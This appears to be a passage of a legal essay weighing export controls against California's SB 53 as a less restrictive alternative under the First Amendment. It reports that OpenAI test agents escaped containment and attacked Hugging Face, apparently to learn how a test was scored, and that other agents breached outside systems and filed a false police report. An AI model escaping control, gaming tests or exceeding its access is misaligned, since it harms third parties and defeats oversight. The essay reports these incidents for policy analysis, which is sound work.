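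The IEEPA claim is the closest to a free speech claim. The Berman Amendment stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that the amendment also protected Fable 5. According to the Harvard essay, the model and its answers arguably qualify. But Lutnick had cited ECRA, which has no such provision, so Legion would have needed to persuade the judge that the limit applied anyway. If a court ruled that a model's answers are informational materials, a developer could cite that ruling to argue that they are also speech.

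No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the department that could restore its product, and a settlement was likely to bring relief sooner than a judgment. A company in that position has good reason not to assert its rights in court, which is one of the dangers the *Freedman* safeguards are meant to prevent. The letter set no deadline for a decision, and the government never had to justify the order to a judge.

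### One company, two models and every user

The order named only one company and two of its models, but in practice it cut off every customer of either model.

| | Order as written | Order in effect | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it restricts | Anthropic and foreign users of two models | Anthropic and all users of two models | All frontier developers, but no users |
| Speech it burdens | Foreigners' conversations with the models | Everyone's conversations with the models | Reports the developers must write |
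| Fit with the danger | Leaves American attackers free to use both models | Stops all misuse of both models, along with all legitimate use | Stops nobody directly, but may improve safeguards |

A developer could argue that the shutdown happened only because Anthropic had too little notice, and that with a few months to prepare, it might have checked passports or immigration papers and kept serving Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that switching the models off may have served a political purpose, but he does not show that Anthropic had an easier way to comply.

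With nationality checks, the order would certainly have burdened less speech. But every American would have had to prove citizenship or permanent residence before asking a question, and some would have stayed away because they wanted privacy or lacked the documents. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court accepted age checks for websites with sexual material that minors have no right to see. Extending that ruling to identity checks for a general-purpose tool, most of whose answers anyone may lawfully read, would be a large step. The order would still have cut off foreign students and engineers living in the United States, who have their own First Amendment rights.

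### The burden compared with SB 53

SB 53 would have let Anthropic release Fable 5 on June 9 once it had published a transparency report. If California later thought the company had broken its own safety framework, the state could have sought a fine in court while the models stayed online. The federal order stated no standard for Anthropic to meet and exposed it to criminal penalties if it let any foreigner keep using either model.

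A defender of the order can answer that it did not require Anthropic to say anything, whereas SB 53 compels speech. If the company's models are tools and their answers are nobody's speech, an order to switch them off burdens speech no more than an order to recall a faulty car. Salib and colleagues come fairly close to this view, although they accept that a model is a tool for expression and therefore gets some protection. A court that gave the answers no protection would have to find the order less restrictive of speech than even one page of compelled disclosure.

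For people who use the models, it would be strange to call the export order less restrictive than SB 53. A journalist who could not finish an article with Fable 5 on June 13 lost more than a reader loses when SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe its safety tests. *Ashcroft* considered practical effects of this kind, and under that approach SB 53 is easily the less restrictive of the two.

The terms for ending the order were also stricter than SB 53 in one respect. Anthropic agreed to hand over its most advanced models for government testing before release, which California does not require of developers, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic stopped doing so.

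### The free speech objections

EFF has made the most direct First Amendment case against the order. It argues that people need access to important software to exercise their freedom of expression. Its comparison with the encryption controls of the 1990s is imperfect, because Daniel Bernstein, who challenged those controls, wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic was keeping its code and weights secret. EFF has a stronger argument on behalf of users, whose interest in reading the models' answers does not depend on whether weights are speech.

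EFF also objected that the order was more burdensome than necessary. It did not think Mythos was uniquely dangerous, and pointed out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. It cited cybersecurity experts who warned that the order kept defenders from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers found them. If they were right, the order may have increased the danger it was supposed to reduce. Lutnick's decision to restore access for infrastructure operators first suggests that the government thought this argument had some merit.

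The most serious objection is that the government may have been punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The First Amendment forbids officials from retaliating against a company for its speech, even by using powers they otherwise have. Sacks denied any link between the two disputes. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models.

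None of this proves retaliation, but it shows how easily an official could use a private letter to retaliate, because nobody outside the department can compare the letter with a published standard. Mayer Brown suggests a better method, in which BIS would publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern and apply them to every developer. A company that wants to offer access controls as its alternative should propose such a rule instead of defending the June order. The company would still have to explain what happens to users who cannot prove their nationality.

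### The voluntary framework

On June 2, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly avoids a licensing regime, which Sacks had wanted to prevent, according to Axios. Anthropic had been working with the government on this approach for weeks, and it says officials explicitly approved Fable 5's release before the Commerce Department restricted it.

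OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) and Mayer Brown report that, at the government's request, OpenAI at first gave the model only to partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release. It received no export order, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

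Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive as a description of the incentives, because a company may legally refuse an early test but knows that Commerce can respond the same evening with a letter it does not have to explain. The framework's defenders can point out that no rule requires approval and that both companies got their models to the public within weeks.

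Courts do not always accept the label "voluntary". In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission said it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court found that the distributors had stopped selling the books because of the threat and treated the scheme as an unlawful prior restraint. An AI company could make a similar claim if it showed that officials had delayed a release by threatening to send an export letter, and if the court accepted that releasing a model involves protected speech.

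The framework could also serve as a less restrictive alternative. If it really is voluntary, it burdens no speech, and unlike an export control it can catch a danger to Americans before a model is released. A developer challenging SB 53 might do better to propose early government testing than a ban on foreign users. California would reply that a company can leave a voluntary program and that the public learns nothing from it. In November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A judge could hardly find that the program works as well as SB 53 without knowing what it requires.

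## Which catastrophic risks export controls can reach

The fourth premise is that export controls would serve the government's interest about as well as the domestic duty does. Whether that is true depends on how the legislature described the interest, because a court measures both options against that description.

### Foreign adversaries or harm from any source

*California SB 53* (2025) opens with sixteen legislative findings. One attributes catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. None of the sixteen mentions foreign governments. The New York State Senate text leaves those examples out of its findings but defines catastrophic risk in the same way as California's.

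If a court described the interest as keeping dangerous AI away from foreign adversaries, export controls would be the obvious tool, and a report on the risks of a chatbot used within California would seem irrelevant. If the court described the interest as preventing mass harm from any source, export controls would help only where something has to cross a border or reach a foreign person. A developer would argue for the first description and California for the second, and the findings favor California.

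The broad description makes the state's own law look incomplete. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and that more legislation may be needed. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court faulted California for restricting violent games while ignoring other violent entertainment. California could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Court upheld a limit on fundraising by judicial candidates under strict scrutiny and explained that a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

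California might also cite another finding, which gives the legislature's intent as "to create more transparency", and argue that no export control can serve that goal. A court would probably resist this argument, since it would let a state defend any compelled disclosure by saying that it wanted disclosure. Transparency is more plausibly a means of preventing catastrophes.

### A foreign state's own model

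Chip controls are aimed at this danger. They have probably left Chinese companies short of computing power, although the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading public models in December 2026. Weight controls stop a foreign government from buying a finished American model, and access controls limit what its engineers can learn from one. SB 53 adds almost no protection because California has no practical way to fine a military laboratory in Beijing, even though the law's definition of a frontier developer isn't limited to American companies.

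Export controls are clearly the better tool here, but some of the danger falls outside the interest California stated. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If military hackers directed a model throughout an attack that shut down a power grid, the attack would not meet that part of the definition. The part covering expert-level help with a nuclear or biological weapon does not depend on how closely anyone supervised the model.

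### Stolen weights

A foreign government could also steal an American model. Export license requirements do little to prevent theft because a thief would ignore them. The diffusion rule's security conditions might have protected weights stored in foreign data centers, but BIS has repealed the rule. Chip controls help only slightly, since running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one.

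SB 53 addresses the owner's security directly by requiring a large developer to publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", which covers a dishonest employee in California as well as a foreign intelligence service. Insiders and trusted recipients can also leak weights. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

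But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, and its reporting rule counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to tell the state. New York's act has the same gap. A federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

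### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can use distillation, training another model on a model's answers, to copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and use them to train a small model that Meta had already built. In their own blind comparison, the resulting model did about as well as OpenAI's on simple requests. Copying a frontier model's skill at programming or biology takes far more answers and much more computing power.

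Companies now copy AI models on a large scale by training on their answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A copy made this way may lack the original's safeguards, because the copier decides which answers to train on.

Controls on model weights cannot stop distillation, because the copier trains on the model's outputs and the weights never leave the developer's servers. Chip controls slow distillation, because the copier still has to train a model. An access control would forbid it outright, but a company that already uses fake accounts will also lie about where its users are. The rules on what a developer may send users depend on who and where they are, but users can hide their identity and falsify their location, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs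 Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes.

Developers can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar questions. A legislature could require them to, but SB 53 doesn't. Export controls and existing domestic duties are both weak against this danger, and a court might treat them as equally effective, which would help the developer under strict scrutiny.

### Misuse inside the United States

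Americans have carried out serious attacks at home. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If a similar attacker in the United States asked an American chatbot for help today, export controls would not apply because nothing would be exported.

Whether sharing a model's answer violates export controls can depend on who receives it. Just Security describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model gave at least one answer that probably counts as controlled military data. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test shows only that models can produce such material. Sending one of those answers to an engineer in Moscow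 could be a crime, but an American citizen in Texas can receive the same answer without any export taking place.

A domestic duty can apply to both users. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they test for dangerous abilities and what they do about them, and a stricter law could require particular safeguards. Professional testers have got past models' safeguards more than 70% of the time, according to research that Just Security cites. By Anthropic's count, the classifier it added to Fable 5 did better, at least against the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Even an imperfect safeguard would prevent more misuse by Americans than a rule that applies only to foreigners.

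### Foreign open-weight models

American export controls restrict what leaves the country, so they don't stop people in the United States from downloading models released abroad. Chip limits may delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but they cannot remove one that is already online. SB 53 has the same limitation. California could try to fine a foreign developer that failed to publish a safety framework, but the weights would remain available.

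Criminals are already using open models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Such resellers would also help people evade a nationality check.

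The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For hacking, the most useful alternative to both export controls and domestic safety duties may therefore be helping hospitals and utilities secure their computers, which burdens no speech. A developer could propose that instead of export controls, but it would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

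Foreign models also undermine restrictions on American ones. BIS may relax a control when buyers can get a comparable item abroad, and a developer could argue that a safety duty should be relaxed for the same reason, because a user whom an American model refuses can turn to a Chinese one. SB 53 partly blocks this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

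### A developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organization that investigated independently in August, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

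The harm was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but the attack fits two kinds of incident in the statute: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Export controls would not have applied, because the attack did not require a foreign buyer to obtain chips or a foreign person to obtain the weights or an account.

After the news about OpenAI broke, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges several more incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The complaint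 also quotes a warning Anthropic gave investors that month that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. That warning would make it awkward for the company to call the danger speculative in court.

On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It replied to the suit that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking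 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. He wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that if general laws already let California punish unsafe testing, the state may not need to make companies publish anything. That argument is better than one about exports because it at least concerns the same danger. Its weakness is that the suit came four months after the attack and investigators needed a subpoena. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

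### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to the attack by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require frontier developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, and companies would have to report incidents and preserve technical records of them, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar shutdown requirement.

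DW cautions that the government would still depend on companies to cooperate, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn to get around the switch. But the bill would deal with models in testing, which the voluntary program of early government access does not.

A duty to build a shutdown system regulates conduct, but an actual shutdown order could cut off millions of users, as the June export order did, and might face a First Amendment challenge. The challenger could ask for a narrower order or a quick hearing, but could not plausibly propose an export control as the alternative, because it would not stop a model running out of control on its developer's own computers.

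### The dangers compared

| Danger | Chip controls | Weight controls | Access controls | Domestic duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state builds its own model | Slow it down | Stop it from buying a finished model | Limit what it can learn from answers | Almost no effect |
| Theft of weights | Little effect | Little effect, except through security rules for copies abroad | No effect | Most direct tool, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard |
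| Copying by training on answers | Some delay | No effect | Aimed at this, but easy to evade | Monitoring could help, but SB 53 does not require it |
| Misuse inside the country | No effect | No effect | No effect on citizens | Testing and safeguards, both imperfect |
| Foreign open-weight models | May delay future models | No effect | No effect | Almost no effect |
| A developer's own system acts against instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect | Containment, monitoring and shutdown |

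A judge should weigh the risks by size rather than count rows. If foreign states accounted for nearly all the risk of catastrophe, chip controls could reduce it more than every domestic duty combined. Nobody has reliable figures for each source's share of the risk, and researchers disagree about which dangers are greatest. But chip controls already exist, and SB 53 addresses the risks they leave. A developer would therefore have to argue that tightening the controls would prevent at least as much harm as SB 53 does, not just that the foreign danger is large. The foreign harm prevented would have to make up for the domestic dangers that the controls don't reach.

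### Whether domestic duties work

The developer can reply that export controls may do nothing about rogue agents, but if SB 53 also does nothing, the two measures are equally effective. Under strict scrutiny, the challenger wins if a less restrictive alternative is as effective as the law. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and already required large developers to publish a plan for managing the risks of using their own models internally.

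Its incident-reporting rule might not even have covered the attack. The statute requires a report when a catastrophe occurs, when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither of the first two happened here. California could argue that the agents met the third condition. OpenAI could answer that escaping is not deceiving, or that the statute excludes the behavior because it arose in a test designed to elicit it. The second answer seems weak, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill.

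Research on disclosure in other fields gives California some support. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, studied mining companies after Congress made them include safety records in their financial reports. Injuries fell by about 13%, even though the records had already been public elsewhere. Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

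Later analysis has contradicted other results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning. When Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they found no such benefit. A salmonella outbreak had inflated the earlier figures.

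All these researchers could count injuries or illnesses before and after a rule. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so a year without one doesn't show that a rule worked. California's first official summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. These summaries will help show whether companies report incidents, but not how many disasters the reporting prevented.

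The events of 2026 provide some indirect evidence that disclosure can be useful. Once the Hugging Face attack was public, Anthropic checked its own tests and found incidents it had missed, and OpenAI tightened its testing environments and internet access. Publicity evidently made both companies act. However, the publicity came from a victim's discovery and voluntary statements, so it is not evidence that SB 53 produces disclosure.

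An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A duty to notify victims promptly could have given officials three more months to check for damage. SB 53 does not clearly impose that duty, so California could more easily use the case to defend incident reporting in general than to defend SB 53's reporting rules.

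Published promises also give the state something to enforce. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish such promises, follow them and avoid misleading statements about them. Prosecutors and employees can then compare a company's conduct with its promises, even if the company might otherwise have made none.

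This modest evidence would probably be enough under intermediate scrutiny, especially if the court accepted reasonable predictions, as in *TikTok*. Under strict scrutiny, a judge who wanted the kind of proof demanded in *Playboy* could find it too weak. But California would then have failed to justify SB 53 whether or not export controls existed, so the comparison with them would add little.

### Several narrow tools together

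The developer can rely on more than one alternative. In *McCullen*, the clinic case, the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for neglecting several narrower tools, none of which would have done everything the buffer zone did. The developer could similarly propose tighter chip limits, a license for private transfers of weights, and identity checks for foreign users.

This package would cover more foreign dangers than chip limits alone, but its identity checks would add a serious burden on speech. It would not cover an American attacker or a developer's own agents. To cover those, the developer would have to add domestic measures, such as security standards for weights, rules for isolating dangerous tests, a shutdown requirement and lawsuits against companies that endanger the public.

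With those additions, the package might well prevent more harm than a published safety report while burdening less speech, because most of the new measures regulate conduct. A judge could then accept the fourth premise for SB 53's publication duties. But the domestic rules would prevent most of that harm, and the company would have avoided a duty to write reports by recommending much heavier regulation of its laboratories. Regulators would also need some way to learn about an escape before a victim reported it, and the simplest is to require the developer to tell them, which would also compel speech.

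## Whether a state can be faulted for not using a federal tool

California could write its own security standards for model weights or rules for isolating dangerous tests, but not its own export controls, because controlling exports is a federal power. All the frontier safety laws passed so far are state laws, so a developer who challenged one by pointing to export controls would be faulting a state for not using a power it lacks. The fifth premise holds only if a court accepts that argument.

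### Why a state could hardly control exports

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. The Supreme Court reads this power as limiting the states even where Congress has not acted. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), it struck down a local tax on Japanese companies' shipping containers, partly because the United States needs to speak "with one voice" in foreign trade.

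*South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984) involved something close to a state export control. Alaska required buyers of state-owned timber to process the logs in Alaska before export, and one buyer wanted to ship whole logs to Japan. The Court ruled against Alaska and noted that state restrictions on foreign commerce get especially close scrutiny. California would probably have a weaker case for restricting exports of Anthropic's weights, because it does not own them as Alaska had owned the timber.

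A state also risks interfering with federal policy. In 1996 Massachusetts made it very hard for companies that did business in Burma to sell to state agencies. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the President adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal law displaced the state's, even though the two governments shared a goal. Congress had chosen a particular amount of pressure, and the President could not bargain with Burma by offering to lift sanctions he did not control. A California ban on sending H200 chips to China would create the same kind of conflict, because BIS decided in January 2026 to consider those sales case by case.

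In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court went further and struck down a state law mainly because it intruded on foreign affairs. Oregon would not let people in East Germany inherit from an Oregon resident unless, among other things, they could show that their government would let them keep the money. In applying this law, state judges had ended up judging foreign governments. A state export control would have the same flaw if it singled out countries the state distrusted. However, the Court has rarely relied on *Zschernig* since.

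*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the foreign-affairs case most like a dispute over SB 53, because it also concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. After California passed it, President Clinton agreed with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through voluntary programs. The Supreme Court struck down the law five to four, writing that California was using "an iron fist" where the President had chosen "kid gloves".

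SB 53 is legally safer than the insurance law because it concerns what developers do with their own models today, treats American and foreign companies alike, and does not interfere with any agreement a President has made with another country.

California would face another obstacle if it instead copied the June 2026 order and told Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many state laws that treat noncitizens living lawfully in the country worse than citizens, but they give Congress much more freedom to pass such laws.

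Congress can authorize states to use some of its power. In 2007 it passed a law letting them drop investments in companies with certain business in Sudan. It has passed no similar law for AI exports.

### What "available" means

The state's best argument comes from the wording of *McCullen*, the clinic case. The Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for not seriously trying less intrusive tools "readily available to it". The words "to it" suggest that a court should ask what this particular government could have done. The Court also mentioned a federal statute that punishes people for obstructing clinics, but it suggested that Massachusetts could pass a similar law, not that the state should leave the job to federal prosecutors.

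In other decisions, the Supreme Court has also pointed to alternatives that the state itself could use. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina had made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity. The Court suggested that the state could publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud. In its 2018 decision on crisis pregnancy centers, it suggested that California could run its own information campaign. No Supreme Court decision appears to have struck down a state law on speech because Congress could have done something milder. But nobody in these cases proposed a remedy that only Congress could supply, so they do not settle the question.

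A developer would answer that the First Amendment protects speakers, and that a company forced to publish a risk assessment bears the same burden whichever legislature requires it. It seems strange to let a government burden speech more because it has fewer powers. The Supreme Court held in *Schneider v. State* (1939) that towns could not ban handing out leaflets to keep their streets clean, since they could punish people who litter. If a state took away its towns' power to fine litterers, a leaflet ban would surely still be unconstitutional.

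This is a good argument, but the leaflet ban would fail anyway because it suppresses a great deal of speech to prevent a small nuisance. The state could also, at any time, give its towns the power to fine litterers. California can ask Congress for tighter export controls, but it cannot enact them or order anyone else to.

The developer's best precedent is *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, the federal government must use the least restrictive means when it substantially burdens religious exercise. The Department of Health and Human Services had required employers' health plans to cover contraceptives, and the family that owned a chain of craft stores objected to four of them. Justice Samuel Alito suggested that the government could pay for these four itself. The department argued that the test never requires an entirely new program, but Alito disagreed.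 Paying for the contraceptives would probably have required money from Congress, so Alito was willing to consider an alternative that the department could not carry out alone.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. Alito did not need the idea, because the department already had a milder arrangement for religious nonprofits. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote Alito needed for a majority, wrote separately that the case did not require the Court to decide whether the government must create a new program. Most importantly, the department and Congress are both part of the federal government. The act has not applied to the states since a 1997 ruling, so *Hobby Lobby* would help a developer much more against a federal safety duty than against SB 53.

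In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), a free speech case, the Supreme Court considered another government's powers. A federal law kept brewers from printing alcohol content on beer labels, and federal lawyers defended it partly as a way to help the states, which also regulate alcohol. The Court replied that the states had ample authority of their own and did not seem to need help. A developer could apply the same reasoning in reverse and argue that the federal government can protect national security without California. But the alternatives the Court named in *Coors*, such as limiting the alcohol in beer, were all things Congress itself could have done. California could also say that it is protecting people in California, which is its own responsibility.

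Two decisions from outside free speech law favor the state. In *Coral Construction v. King County* (1991), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a county program that favored minority-owned contractors. It expected the county to consider race-neutral alternatives but accepted the county's explanation that the law did not allow them, reasoning that a court could not require the county to do something that might be illegal. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Maine's ban on importing live baitfish, which could carry parasites. The challengers argued that the state could inspect the fish instead, but nobody had developed a suitable test, and the Court held that the "abstract possibility" of one did not make it an available alternative.

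On balance the state has the better argument. It would be unfair to fault California for controls that no federal official has imposed, but a court can still count federal controls already in force. In *Brown*, the video game industry's own ratings weakened California's claim that it needed a law, even though the state did not run them. Existing chip controls may likewise reduce the risk that SB 53 is meant to address.

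The federal power may be incomplete, since BIS may need a new statute to restrict access to a model. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* asks Congress to consider creating a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Until Congress acts, a developer who proposes access controls may be faulting California for not doing what even the President cannot lawfully do.

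### The same statute from two legislatures

Suppose Congress and California pass identical acts that make large AI developers publish their risk assessments, and a court applies strict scrutiny to both. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the following figures, though nobody could really know them. AI catastrophes would kill 100 people over ten years. The publication duty would save 10 of them, and tighter limits on chip exports would save 12 while burdening almost no speech.

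The developer should win its challenge to the federal act because Congress could have chosen the chip limits, which save more people and burden less speech. After the ruling, Congress could enact those limits, and the public would be safer than before.

If a less restrictive alternative counts whenever any American government could adopt it, California's act fails too. But California cannot enact the chip limits itself after a court strikes down its act, and Congress may not want to. If Congress does nothing, the 10 people the state's act would have saved will die.

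If an alternative counts only when the government that passed the law could adopt it, a court would uphold California's act but strike down an identical federal one. This seems odd because it gives the state more freedom than Congress to compel speech about a national danger. The result makes more sense given that Congress can turn to export controls instead, which California can't, and can also override the state's law.

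| | Act of Congress | California's identical act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the legislature tighten export controls instead? | Yes | No |
| What happens if the court strikes down the act | Congress can enact the chip limits | Nothing replaces the act unless Congress chooses to intervene |
| Deference when the legislature calls export controls inadequate against a foreign threat | Considerable | Little |
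| Risk of preemption | None | Real |

This disagreement about availability matters mostly under strict scrutiny, because both acts would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny even if the court compared them with chip limits.

### Deference on national security

Courts often accept the federal government's judgment about foreign threats, even when speech is at stake. The leading case is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist. An American human rights organization wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully.

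The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid this. It applied a stricter test than ordinary intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted what the organization could say to the group. But it accepted the government's view that even peaceful help frees up a terrorist group's resources and makes the group look more legitimate, and it did not require the government to prove each step of that reasoning. The majority gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the State Department because information about foreign threats can be hard to obtain and assess.

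The decision would help Congress defend a safety duty against the argument that export controls would be less restrictive. If Congress found that chip limits could not stop a foreign group from misusing American models, a court might accept that finding without the kind of evidence the Supreme Court demanded in *Playboy*. But the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organizations. Findings about foreign terrorists would do less to justify a law aimed at a company's own agents or at domestic users.

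A state gets little help from *Humanitarian Law Project*. California has no diplomats or foreign intelligence service, so it cannot claim the expertise the justices relied on. Claiming a national security purpose could even hurt the state, because describing SB 53 as protection against China would make the law look more like foreign policy and make export controls seem a more natural substitute. California should therefore defend the law as a public safety measure.

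Courts do not always defer to states that restrict First Amendment rights, even for public safety. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked New York's pandemic limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services. The Court acknowledged that the justices were not public health experts, but pointed out that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building, which New York had the power to do itself.

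### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two rulings from 2026 show how far federal judges now defer on AI and national security. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department relied on two statutes.

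Anthropic won first in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but, citing *Humanitarian Law Project*, said this does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials had conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into models it had already delivered and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

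Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models, which would have implied that the models were essential to national security. Soon after the designation, an official told the company that a deal was "very close". Lin found the measures far broader than the risk, since they covered agencies with no security role and contractors' non-military business. An appeal looked likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

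Four weeks later Anthropic lost the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had ample support for excluding Claude from its supply chain. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and saw it as a problem with the commercial version that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

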